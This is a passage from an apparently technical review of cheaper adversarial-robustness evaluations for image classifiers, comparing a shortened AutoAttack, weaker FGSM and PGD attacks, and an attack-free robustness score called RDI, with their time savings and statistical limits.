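*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) shortens AutoAttack itself by using a quarter of the CIFAR test images, 40 gradient steps instead of 100, and no FAB. The argument for fewer steps is that images that become misclassified usually do so early in the attack. If Square Attack keeps its 5,000 queries and APGD its nine targets, these changes cut the total running time to about a seventh. Most of the saving comes from using fewer images. Dropping FAB and 60% of the remaining gradient steps cuts the time per image by only about 40%, and Square Attack then accounts for four-fifths of what remains. With 2,500 images, the standard error is about one percentage point,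 so the shortened test can't distinguish models whose accuracies differ by a few tenths of a point.

A weaker attack can be enough when only the ranking matters. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of many properties of image classifiers, used FGSM and PGD, then checked its conclusions with AutoAttack, and nearly all of them held. In two comparisons, robustness improved under FGSM and PGD but stayed the same under AutoAttack, though those differences were not statistically significant. A weaker attack still gives a looser upper bound on robust accuracy than AutoAttack does.

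*RDI* (2025) computes a robustness score from the features that a network extracts from unaltered images, without running an attack. Across five datasets, this took on average one-thirtieth as long as a PGD evaluation. The formula gives the same saving for a single forward pass compared with ten steps of PGD. The score can help sort many models quickly, but computing it produces no adversarial examples, so it gives no upper bound on robust accuracy.
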